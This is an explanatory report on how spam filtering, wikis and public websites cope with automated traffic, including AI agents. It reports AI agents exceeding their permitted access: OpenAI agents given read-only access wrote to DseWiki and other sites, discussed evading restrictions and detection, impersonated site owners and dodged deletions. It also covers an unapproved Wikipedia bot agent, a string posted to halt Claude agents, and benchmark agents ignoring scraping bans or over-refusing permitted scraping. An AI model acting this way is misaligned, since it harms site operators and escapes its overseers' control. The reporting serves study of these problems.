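Filters protected individual inboxes very well but did not make spam unprofitable. Because an extra message cost almost nothing, spammers could respond to better filters by sending more. Some engineers proposed requiring senders to do a small computation for each message, but the large mail services focused on identifying senders instead.

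### From judging messages to identifying senders

SMTP originally let anyone put any address in a message's "From" line. Mail services now use three main checks, which Yahoo's *FAQs* explain for senders:

- *SPF* (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the internet addresses that may send its mail.
- *DKIM* (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature that shows which domain takes responsibility for a message and whether anyone has changed it since.
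- *DMARC* (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) lets the owner publish what receivers should do with mail that claims to come from the domain but passes neither of the other checks.

These systems are still developing. The Internet Engineering Task Force moved DMARC onto its standards track only in May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

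None of the three shows whether anyone wants a message, so a spammer can register a domain, set everything up correctly and pass them all. They do tie mail to a name, which lets a mail service keep a record of how each domain is used. But domains can be cheap pseudonyms too. The security company Kaspersky found in *Spam and phishing in 2025* that 21.6% of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal information, had addresses ending in .xyz, and attributed the popularity of such endings to low registration prices. Mail services therefore treat new senders cautiously. Google advises senders to increase their volume gradually, which resembles the dues that newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model.

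Google and Yahoo made authentication compulsory for bulk senders in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A domain that does this once counts as a bulk sender permanently. Bulk senders must use all three authentication systems and let people unsubscribe from marketing emails with one click. Google also asks them to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. At 5,000 messages a day, those limits are about five and 15 complaints. Yahoo has similar rules but doesn't publish a volume threshold.

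Microsoft began rejecting bulk mail that failed its own authentication rules on 5 May 2025, as BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported. Its threshold is also 5,000 messages a day. Google stepped up its enforcement that November. Low-volume senders face lighter requirements, and Google's *Email sender guidelines* ask them for either SPF or DKIM. The rules thus partly replace the effort that once made sending many messages harder than sending a few.

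The rules have clearly increased authentication. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays Google figures showing 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% reduction. The effect on spam is less clear. Kaspersky estimates that spam fell from 47.3% of the world's email in 2024 to 45.0% in 2025, though it rose to 52.9% in November 2025. Such a small annual decline could have many causes.

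Many domain owners also do only the minimum to comply. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) examined the public mail settings of the web's most popular domains and found that 458,467 of them had a DMARC record. Only 46.9% of these domains used it to request that receivers quarantine or reject all mail that failed the checks. The most common record requested no action, which was enough to satisfy the 2024 rules.

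Spammers have found ways to send mail from trusted companies' own servers. Kaspersky describes how they create a survey in Google Forms, put a fraudulent message in its description, and complete the survey using the victim's email address. Google then sends the victim a genuine notification containing the message. Others opened accounts on OpenAI's platform, put the fraudulent text in the field for their organisation's name, and invited victims to join. A mail service can't simply block Google or OpenAI, because most of their messages are legitimate.

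### What happened to small mail servers

In 2016, 44.6% of the popular domains in Berezin's data that could receive mail ran their own mail servers. By July 2026, 22.4% did. Google received mail for 21.8% of the domains and Microsoft for 16.8%. Berezin works for an email marketing firm, but he used public data from the OpenINTEL project, and other researchers have seen a similar trend. *From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener, 2025) studied the domains of five European countries and found that smaller providers were losing share in all five, and that the top five providers hosted up to 70.1% of email in one of them.

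Samples of popular domains may exaggerate how concentrated email is among a few providers. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covers 30.3 million domains and reports shares of only 12.0% for Google and 9.6% for Microsoft. However, many domains hardly use email. Toorop's *Who is "really" running email?* notes that the hosting company OVH automatically sets up mail for domains registered with it, even if their owners only want a website. Counts of domains therefore don't show how much mail each provider handles.

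This shift is partly due to the convenience of paying a company to run email, but defences against spam have also made it difficult to run a small server. Sean Kamath, who runs two servers for his family, wrote in a comment on Berezin's article that Google usually marks his mail as spam and that Hotmail claims he is on a blocklist. He feared that a stricter DMARC policy might make things worse, and he had no time to process the reports it would generate.

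Recipients can lose out too. In a comment on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, one user described buying event tickets with a personal address that forwarded mail to an Outlook.com account. A message needed to confirm the address never arrived, and the user blamed Microsoft's new rules. This was only the user's guess, but forwarding is a known weakness of SPF because the forwarding server is usually missing from the original sender's list of approved servers. Google exempts forwarded mail from one of its DMARC requirements.

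Email's open protocol still lets anyone set up a mail server, but a few companies largely determine whether that server's messages arrive. Yahoo lets new senders request a review of their reputation but says even this doesn't guarantee delivery.

### Usenet and NoSleep

Most newcomers to a community aren't spammers, but they can still overwhelm it. For years Usenet, a network of discussion groups, had a wave of newcomers every September, when university students first got access. Regular members taught them the customs, and the groups had usually settled down by winter. According to Bmann Consulting's *Eternal September*, internet providers began to open Usenet to many more people in late 1993, and America Online, a large commercial provider, connected its customers in March 1994. New users then arrived all year, faster than the old ones could teach them, and longtime members called this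 period the September that never ended.

Longtime members may idealise the earlier community. Boing Boing (2015) quotes a former user named Fischer, who remembered a "vibrant, enlightened world of serious discourse" but attributed most of that memory to having been an arrogant geek in his early 20s. He said that an elitist clique often feels open and welcoming to the people inside it. Some of what longtime members experienced as decline may have been the loss of their own privileged position.

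A community can withstand a surge of newcomers. NoSleep, a Reddit forum where people write and read horror stories, had a sudden and lasting increase in members and eventually reached millions. *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, 2016) concluded from interviews with participants that the forum had survived without major incident. The paper credited active, well-coordinated moderators, members who felt responsible for the community and helped enforce its norms, and software that limited violations. A follow-up post, *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Community Data Science Collective, 2017), also mentions that moderators prepared for the surge and that members wanted to protect the forum's immersive atmosphere.

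Usenet also had committed members, but in most of its groups nobody had the authority to remove a message everywhere or slow the arrival of newcomers. Many separately run servers carried copies of each discussion, and members could do little except complain, explain the customs or filter what they saw themselves. NoSleep's moderators could act for the whole forum, and its software automated some of their work.

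The comparison covers only two communities, so it can't show which of NoSleep's three advantages mattered most. Interviews with participants in a community that survived may also miss people who left because of the changes. The differences between the advantages matter for agents because moderators and software can deal with them too, while members' willingness to help is harder to extend. That willingness depends on newcomers coming to care about the community. When some do, a surge of people also brings new volunteers, so review capacity can grow along with the number of contributions. A surge of agents brings no such volunteers unless their operators join in.

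### How far the comparison with agents goes

Agents resemble spam in that an extra action takes the sender little effort but can create a lot of work for the recipient. An operator whose agents send 10,000 requests may be satisfied if one succeeds, and has little reason to consider the work the other 9,999 create for recipients. The history of email also suggests that blocked operators will change names or work through other people's systems.

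Recipients would have lost almost nothing if all 347.6 million of the Storm botnet's pharmacy emails had disappeared. But an agent that asks a restaurant for a table may be acting for someone who wants to eat there, so the restaurant can't infer much from the fact that a program sent the request. If it refuses 1,000 automated requests and only one comes from a real customer, it loses one booking. If 400 do, it loses 400, and a rule against all automated requests becomes expensive.

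The sender's domain may not help much either. One company's servers may send requests for millions of users, some honest and some not, as Google's servers do with Forms notifications. A site that judges requests by domain must either block the honest users or let the dishonest ones through. To tell them apart, it would need a way to keep records on individual operators.

Email systems can also put a suspicious message in a junk folder, where it usually does no harm and the recipient can still retrieve it. Many shared systems lack this safeguard, because an action such as a wiki edit or a booking normally takes effect at once. A community could hold such actions until somebody approves them, but it would have to give up default trust and find people to do this work.

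Finally, Gmail handles enough messages to detect when 0.3% of a sender's recipients complain. A wiki with a dozen active volunteers might get only a few edits from each operator, far too few to estimate such a rate. The wiki could use a larger company's reputation data, but would then depend on that company's judgement, much as Kamath's family depends on Google's and Microsoft's.

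## What happens to open wikis when agents write to them?

An open wiki can undo a bad edit only if somebody notices it. In 2026, agents edited both the English-language Wikipedia, which many people watch, and DseWiki, a little-watched German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

### How a wiki repairs itself

A page's history typically keeps its old versions, along with the time of each edit and the editor's name or internet address. Anyone can compare two versions to see what changed. When someone reverts an edit by restoring the version before it, the reverted version stays in the history, so others can review the decision and reverse it if the edit was fine.

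Finding bad edits takes more work. Volunteers called patrollers go through Wikipedia's list of recent changes. Other editors keep watchlists, which show them when someone changes a page they care about. Programs deal with many of the obvious cases. ClueBot NG, for example, has for years scored new edits for signs of vandalism and reverted the worst ones, often within seconds. But a program can recognise a page full of insults far more easily than a well-written paragraph with one false claim in it.

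If someone keeps making bad edits, administrators can block the account or address. They can also protect a page, which restricts who may edit it. On the English Wikipedia, a semi-protected page normally accepts edits only from accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits. This stops most casual vandals, but an operator can easily get past it by having agents make ten harmless edits and wait. Protecting a page also does little against agents that will write on any page they can, because the rest of the wiki stays open.

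### Bots and AI text on Wikipedia

Wikipedia does not trust bots by default. Its bot policy normally requires an operator to use a separate account, identify it as a bot, describe the task and get approval first. The experienced volunteers who handle these requests usually ask for a trial run, and other editors can object. The operator has to respond to complaints, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or lacks approval. Under the policy's long-standing guideline, bots doing work that isn't urgent should make about one edit every ten seconds, which allows about 8,640 a day.

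Approval works well for older bots because 50 trial edits give editors a good idea of what the next 50,000 will look like. An agent might write about a chemist one day and a bridge the next, so editors can learn much less from a trial about what it will do later.

On 20 March 2026, volunteers on the English Wikipedia prohibited using large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, "to generate or rewrite article content", saying that such text often violates several of the site's core content policies. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) describes two exemptions. Editors may have a model suggest copyedits to their own writing, as long as it adds no text of its own, and may use one to help with translation. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, leaves such rules to volunteers, and editors of other language versions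 are still discussing theirs.

The rule can save reviewers a lot of work. Checking whether a cited book supports a sentence may take an hour, but an editor who can establish that an AI wrote the passage has grounds to remove it without finding the book. In the break-even model, this lowers c, the effort of a check. However, Wikipedia also loses accurate AI text, and editors must first recognise that text as AI-written, which is difficult if nobody admits to using AI.

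### TomWikiAssist

In early March 2026, shortly before they adopted this rule, editors identified an account called TomWikiAssist as an AI agent. They blocked it indefinitely after finding that it was running unapproved bot scripts. Because the block was based on the older bot policy, editors didn't have to show that the agent's contributions were bad.

On 12 March, TomWikiAssist wrote on its blog that the block was "fair", because it had been editing at scale and had not applied for approval. It also complained that editors had suddenly flagged it after weeks of editing without any trouble, and said its edits were "cited and accurate". But bots need approval even if their edits are accurate.

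The blog also complained that editors had asked whether the agent's owner told it to edit Wikipedia, which it called "a question about agency" and not about policy. But Wikipedia holds operators responsible for their bots, so the editors had a practical reason to look for the person behind this one.

That person was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial technology firm Covexent. He told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. In the blog posts mentioned earlier, the agent claimed that Jacobs told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles itself and he did not approve the changes. His statement does not make clear whether he had particular articles in mind. He also said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so Gizmodo concluded that the agent's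 complaints were not a sign of real independence.

One editor tried to stop the agent by posting a string of text meant to halt any agent built on Anthropic's Claude model. This resembled prompt injection, in which an AI agent wrongly treats text in a document or message as an instruction. The string didn't stop the agent, which called it an attempt at manipulation and posted a warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Jacobs also objected to the string and to the editors' efforts to find out who he was. He considered the ban an overreaction.

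The case was clear under the existing rules, yet volunteers discussed it at length on the account's talk page. That is a lot of attention for one agent with one account, on top of whatever work was needed to check the articles.

### What happened on DseWiki

The agents on DseWiki came from OpenAI and used the wiki to leave messages for one another, with no evident interest in its subject. Seetharaman and Satter first reported this on 4 September 2026 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The same day, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, published a detailed report. They had found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents.

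Agents made roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki under more than 3,700 names, according to the report's figures as summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Most of the dates below come from Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), and the account of visits from OpenAI's network comes from SiliconANGLE.

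| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test edits on a different wiki |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and cleans them up |
| 16 June | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents start making backup copies of pages |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network first appear |
| 22 June | The editing stops |
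| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on another topic |

The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents timed tasks that involved looking up facts on the web. The agents were meant to have only read access, but they found a way to write. They then left answers and source links for other agents that would get the same questions. Some tried to work out which questions would come next. Other messages were about getting around OpenAI's restrictions and avoiding detection.

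Some agents also tried to tamper with the website itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Seetharaman and Satter that this amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the report, saying that agents also impersonated the site's owners.

The moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June, an agent posted a notice saying a "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and named a page to use if the current one was deleted. Agents made backup copies under names the moderator would reach last. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) treats this as a norm the agents developed among themselves, but cautions that it would take a systematic analysis to learn how consistently they followed it.

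DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, according to Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts the site. During the busiest week, the site received 13,000 edits, an average of one every 47 seconds. That is much slower than Wikipedia's guideline allows for a single approved bot, but the edits continued day and night on a site that normally received about two a year.

Account limits would have helped little. The 17,000 posts were spread across 3,700 names, or fewer than five per name on average, so even a limit of five edits a day for each name would have allowed most of the activity. Blocking names would have failed for the same reason. Blocking internet addresses looks more promising, because about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service that few people would use to edit a hobby wiki. However, agents already discussing how to avoid detection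 might have found a way around the block.

### How the posts led back to OpenAI

The wiki's history recorded what the agents posted, when, and under which names, but it could not show who was behind those names. The history was intended for undoing damage, but the researchers also used it to reconstruct pages that the moderator had deleted.

The researchers inferred that the authors were AI agents from their superhuman speed and their close attention to the kind of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models. Many posts also described their authors as agents. About half the names suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can type such a name. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other customers. The visits from OpenAI's network were stronger evidence, particularly since the editing stopped a day after they began.

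Together these clues made a strong circumstantial case, and on 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

The reason the editing stopped is less certain. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the investigators' view that the drop was "likely due to OpenAI intervention". The timing supports this view, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed it, and the agents' tasks could instead have ended on schedule. If OpenAI did intervene on 22 June, the July edits to the wiki suggest that some of its agents could still edit it.

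No one outside the company knows how many agents took part. Simon points out that 3,700 is a count of names that agents gave themselves, and one agent may have used several. The investigators could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. It is also unclear how so many agents found such an obscure site. Willison suggests that they may have been in training, and that successful use of the wiki taught later versions where to look. He asked OpenAI to confirm this.

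### What OpenAI told other people

Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet. At the time, the company was dealing with a separate incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Four people said some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at what the company's agents had done, but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

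In its statement on 5 September, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, "largely as a research question", and had therefore reported it in research publications rather than as security incidents. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting these cases. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that OpenAI did not say in the statement when it learned of the activity. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not give the date.

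Mowshowitz finds the explanation unconvincing. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August and answered a letter from members of Congress on 31 August. Neither document mentioned the wiki. He argues that one of the letter's questions clearly called for mentioning it, and that disclosing such incidents should be compulsory. On 16 September, OpenAI released a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

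A private message in June would have been more useful to people who run wikis than a public framework in September. SiliconANGLE reported on 6 September that OpenAI was still notifying parties its models had affected. Three days later, Leitner, who hosted six of the affected wikis, said the company had not contacted him. Well-run robots in the 1990s gave an address that a server's owner could write to, but the moderator of DseWiki had 3,700 names and no address.

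### The other sites

After the researchers published their data, other people began searching for the same agents on other sites. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups who had looked for text identical to posts on DseWiki, similar usernames, and work on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Everyone the reporters spoke to put the number of additional sites above ten. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Sydney Von Arx, who co-wrote the original report, said her group had credible findings from 23.

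Many of these sites were small and old, including wikis about puzzles and games, a hobbyists' site about text editors, and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. Another wiki, which a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 for a high school chemistry course, received close to 30 edits between May and July, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites*. Agents also left more than 100 messages about the Iowa task on text-sharing sites.

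The evidence for these sites is weaker than for DseWiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a volunteer group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most of its finds were a handful of posts, many had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers had not linked most of the sites to any company. One member had his own AI agent search for names and phrases similar to those in the DseWiki data. This method works well for finding more traces of the same agents but would probably miss agents that wrote differently. The counts can therefore be too high for one group of agents but too low for agents in general.

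A few posts matter less than the surge on DseWiki, since a teacher who visits the wiki can delete 30 edits in a few minutes. But if the owner has forgotten the site, default trust means that agents can post edits and nobody corrects them.

### What difference the watchers made

Wikipedia had patrollers and a rule that covered the case, while DseWiki let anyone post and had very few people looking after it. Even so, DseWiki seems to have responded sooner. Its moderator cleaned up the first posts nine days after they began, whereas TomWikiAssist, by its own account, edited Wikipedia for weeks before anyone objected.

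Any edit stands out on a wiki that gets two a year. On Wikipedia, however, an agent's article with citations looks like thousands of other contributions, and a patroller has to read it carefully to find anything wrong. Agents that produce plausible work may therefore be hardest to spot on the busiest wikis, even though those wikis have the most people watching.

The two wikis differed more in what happened after they detected the agents. Wikipedia's editors could cite a rule the agent had broken, discuss the case and block its only account. The agent complained elsewhere, but it could no longer edit under that name. On DseWiki, one person had to patrol, administer and repair the site, while the agents could work without rest. When the moderator deleted pages, the agents made more.

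Wikipedia's success with TomWikiAssist is limited evidence that it could handle an attack like the one on DseWiki. Wikipedia faced one agent, whose operator wanted to improve the encyclopedia and eventually spoke to a reporter under his own name. Agents using 3,700 names and ignoring the content policies would be a much harder test. But Wikipedia would start with more defences, including filters, protected pages and administrators in many time zones. Posts like those on DseWiki would also be easy to spot, since lists of answers to unrelated questions don't look like encyclopedia articles.

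### The wiki's design or the developer's failure?

The agents' access depended on what Satter and Seetharaman call quirks in older wikis and some other sites. Willison describes the relevant quirk as a design flaw in software more than 20 years old. From this point of view, DseWiki was already vulnerable, and its owners had left outdated software running on a public site with hardly anyone to maintain it. A well-maintained wiki with modern software might not have received any messages from these agents.

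Leitner blames "the people and organizations behind" the AI rather than the AI itself, which in his view was doing what people had created it to do. Mowshowitz also holds OpenAI responsible. Willison criticises the old software, but he also calls the company's assumption about what read access allowed "quite naïve". OpenAI itself describes the episode as misalignment, which treats the agents' behaviour as what went wrong.

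The wiki's flaw mattered only because OpenAI had tried to restrict its agents to reading. DseWiki invited anyone to edit it, so an agent with normal web access would not have needed the flaw to post. The site had been open to edits for about 25 years and had received some 20 in the last ten. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents made thousands of posts, though the company hadn't intended them to post at all.

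The spread to other sites also suggests that the developer is better placed than site owners to address the problem. Cormac Slade Byrd, who also co-wrote the report, told Nolan that the agents tried many venues and approaches. If DseWiki had been closed, they would probably have used another site more heavily. Better containment at OpenAI could have protected all the sites at once, including those whose owners had never heard of AI agents. Mowshowitz also passes on a suggestion to give agents an approved place to communicate that people can read. This might remove one reason for using strangers' websites, though it wouldn't suit tests that require each agent to work alone.

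But containment protects a wiki only from agents that someone is trying to contain. Jacobs wanted TomWikiAssist to edit Wikipedia, so better precautions at OpenAI would not have affected him. The developer's failure best explains what happened to DseWiki, but the wiki's design determines how exposed it remains to the next operator, who may be careless or editing on purpose.

A dormant wiki can simply stop accepting edits and stay online for readers. If all 20 edits DseWiki received in ten years were good, and each was worth ten minutes of volunteers' time, as in the break-even model, then openness was worth 200 minutes over the decade. The operator may have spent at least that long cleaning up in one month. A host such as Leitner could offer to lock several neglected wikis at once. A small wiki that is still active has a harder choice, because it would lose contributors by closing and may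 have only one or two people available when a surge begins.

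## What happens to public websites and APIs when agents query them at scale?

An agent can burden a website without changing anything on it, because every page it reads and every query it sends uses the site's computing time. Most public sites still send their pages to anyone who requests them. They rely on automated visitors to voluntarily follow the rules in robots.txt, terms of service or API policies.

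### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

Wikidata is the free database of facts behind Wikipedia. Researchers, librarians and developers use its query service to look up, for example, which bridges in Portugal opened before 1900. On 7 May 2026, scrapers (programs that collect content in bulk) began sending the service more queries than it could handle.

Wikimedia's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) describes a database that became so busy that many users' queries timed out. The database's built-in request limit also began rejecting updates from Wikimedia's own software, so its data fell behind. That delay triggered a safeguard that restricted requests to Wikidata itself.

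On Friday 8 May, the engineers imposed strict limits on the clients that seemed to be causing the trouble, but the outage continued through the weekend. They had identified those clients from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia projects, and had missed a scraper. Such a sample is good for finding clients that send many requests, but a client that sends 1,000 very demanding queries appears in it only about eight times, among a mass of ordinary page views. On Monday the engineers found the scraper in the query service's own logs and restricted it, and timeouts returned to their normal level.

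The outage lasted just under four days, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which draws on Wikimedia's incident report. At its peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were answering from data more than 20 hours old. Wikimedia later lifted its emergency limits, which had also affected legitimate users. In January, scrapers had taken the service down completely, and a hasty block had shut out a user whose program made two requests an hour. The service was already fragile because it runs on database software that its developers abandoned in 2018.

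### What Wikimedia found in October

The incident report blamed aggressive scrapers without naming anyone. After reading about OpenAI's agents on other sites, the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own records for them and published the results on 5 October 2026. It used both its own investigation and outside research to attribute the activity to OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that the foundation only "believes" OpenAI operated these agents.

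In *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, Muncaster (2026) reports that AI agents made millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's public APIs and crawled millions of pages. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. These queries may have contributed to an outage in May.

The agents edited Wikimedia's wikis too, without the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. Almost all of these edits were tests on practice pages that general readers don't see. Others changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation thinks they were meant to make the tool fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to fetch data through Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts. Some took notes there about their tasks. According to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, the investigation found no evidence that agents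 had stolen information or used the sites to coordinate with one another. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

It is unclear how much these agents contributed to the outage. Wikimedia has not said whether they were the scraper that the sample missed, or how many of their queries arrived in those four days. Suppose 300,000 did, which is less than one a second. If each query took the database 30 seconds, about 26 would be running at any moment, and a fragile service could struggle with that. If the same queries took a tenth of a second each, or arrived over several months, they would hardly affect the service.

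The foundation took almost five months to publicly connect this traffic with OpenAI. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, said she was concerned about the effort this had required and about the growing risks from agents generally. She asked AI companies to make their systems easy to identify so that website owners can choose how to deal with them. Koster had asked robot authors for much the same thing in 1993, when he could expect most of them to read his request.

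### Why bots' requests cost more

Bots account for roughly 35% of Wikimedia's page views but more than 65% of its most resource-intensive requests, according to Wikimedia figures cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026). Per page view, bots therefore make more than three times as many of these requests as people do.

Caching is the main reason a bot can create more work for Wikimedia's main data centres than human readers who view the same number of pages. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in regional caches, close to readers. If 1,000 people read the same article about an election, the first request may have to travel to a main data centre, but the cache can answer the other 999. A bot that reads 1,000 obscure articles may send every request to the main data centre, because nobody else has asked for those pages recently. It can therefore cause up to 1,000 times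 as much work there as the 1,000 people did.

Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues sent simulated AI traffic through a cache. The share of requests that the cache couldn't answer doubled when AI made up a quarter of the traffic and tripled when it made up all of it. Database queries are even harder to cache, because two people rarely ask exactly the same question. Greig reports that bots have also caused large increases in Wikimedia's bandwidth use.

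The break-even model doesn't fit this kind of load well, because each request might be reasonable. A server near its limit behaves more like an overloaded review queue. The harm from one more request depends mostly on how many others arrive at the same time, so checking requests one by one would not reveal it.

### Agents that fetch pages on demand

Many agents read a web page only when a user's question requires it, whereas scrapers collect pages in bulk. Fetches prompted by users grew more than 15-fold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic. To study these fetches, Chen and colleagues built two websites and put unique codes on the pages. Between September and November 2026, they asked AI services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for the codes and used the websites' logs to see which requests each question caused.

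OpenAI and Anthropic typically sent one request per question, while xAI sent a median of six, many of them at the same time. When the website reported an internal error, Anthropic gave up after one request, but OpenAI sent between three and eight. The researchers also had the website return errors with a standard instruction to wait ten seconds before trying again. No service waited and then retried. OpenAI, for example, retried too early after one kind of error and didn't retry after another. Extra requests do the most harm when a website is already struggling. If 1,000 questions lead to such a website and each produces eight requests, it receives 8,000.

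Agents can also reduce a website's load. All three services kept copies of the pages they read and used them to answer other customers. OpenAI kept its copies for about 30 minutes, and the other two kept theirs for a day or more. If 500 people ask about the same news story within half an hour, its publisher may receive one request instead of 500. This helps least with rarely read pages, which take the most resources to serve.

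These copies have drawbacks for publishers. The services largely ignored websites' instructions on how long to keep a page, so a correction could take a day or more to reach users. They also stored errors. Anthropic's service kept reporting that a page was broken for as long as the researchers tested it, up to about 11 hours after they fixed it. A website that returns errors to reduce its load during a busy hour could therefore be missing from answers for the rest of the day.

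Only Anthropic's service requested robots.txt. OpenAI states that the file's rules may not apply to its fetcher because a person initiates each visit, and xAI's documentation doesn't address the question. OpenAI's argument is reasonable, since web browsers don't check robots.txt either and the standard covers crawlers without mentioning user-triggered fetches. But a fetcher gives the page to a program instead of showing it to a person, and one question can trigger far more reading than a person would do. A study cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* found that a single question can lead to 10 to 40 fetches.

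The researchers' own robots.txt files allowed every visitor, so none of the services broke a rule in this test. But a program that never reads the file can't detect when a website's owner has asked it to stay away.

### What agents do when a website forbids scraping

*SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents obey websites' rules against scraping. The researchers collected the terms of service and robots.txt files of 1,895 of the world's most visited websites, of which 1,626 explicitly prohibited scraping in at least one of the two documents. They told agents built on six models to scrape each website's landing page. An agent counted as complying with a prohibition if it fetched no page other than the rules themselves.

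They used eight versions of the instruction. The simplest just named the website. Others reminded the agent that rules exist, linked to the rules, pasted in their full text, or added a warning about breaking the law. The last told the agent to ignore the rules. The researchers also gave 180 people a similar task, in which each person decided whether to press a button to scrape 15 websites. The table shows how often agents and people complied on websites that prohibited scraping.

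| | Neutral instruction | Links to the rules | Full rules and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
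| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

Reading the rules was not enough to make agents follow them. When the instruction included links, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, yet complied on only 14.2% of the websites. In almost 70% of the 535 violations for which the agent gave a reason, it had found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as allowing scraping.

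The first of these mistakes is easy to make, because 1,024 of the 1,626 websites banned scraping only in their terms. An agent that followed robots.txt perfectly but ignored the terms would have complied on at most 602 websites, or 37%. This makes the agents' failures somewhat more excusable, since many programmers would think of robots.txt as the place to look. But with the neutral instruction, all six agents did far worse than 37%.

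Claude's 99.7% in the last column is also less impressive than it looks, because the agent, given the same instruction, refused to scrape 98.5% of the websites that had no prohibition. It apparently reacted to the request to ignore rules and paid little attention to the rules themselves.

With the neutral instruction, people complied about half the time and most agents almost never did, although the paper's abstract describes their compliance as comparable. Much of the difference came from people's general caution. They also declined to scrape 38.9% of the websites that didn't prohibit it, so a prohibition raised their refusal rate by only ten percentage points. When the researchers pasted in the rules without a warning, Claude refused to scrape 83.6% of the websites that prohibited it and only 8.2% of the others, distinguishing between the two groups much better than people did.

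OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models than the ones the benchmark tested, and these may behave differently. The violations it recorded would also have done no noticeable harm, since each involved fetching a page or two from some of the busiest websites in the world.

### Does volume matter more than character?

About half the people in the experiment would have scraped a website that prohibited it. Small communities relied on norms, but this result suggests that websites never depended on every visitor following the rules. Human visitors can ignore a ban on scraping without causing much trouble because copying pages by hand is slow.

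Suppose 1,000 people want material from a website that forbids scraping. Half of them ignore the ban and copy 20 pages each, for a total of 10,000 pages. If they send 1,000 agents instead, and 95% of the agents ignore the ban and copy 2,000 pages each, the total rises to 1.9 million. Worse compliance alone would less than double the total. The rest of the increase comes from each agent copying 100 times as many pages as a person. If developers raised the agents' compliance to 90%, the total would fall to 200,000 pages, still 20 times what the people copied.

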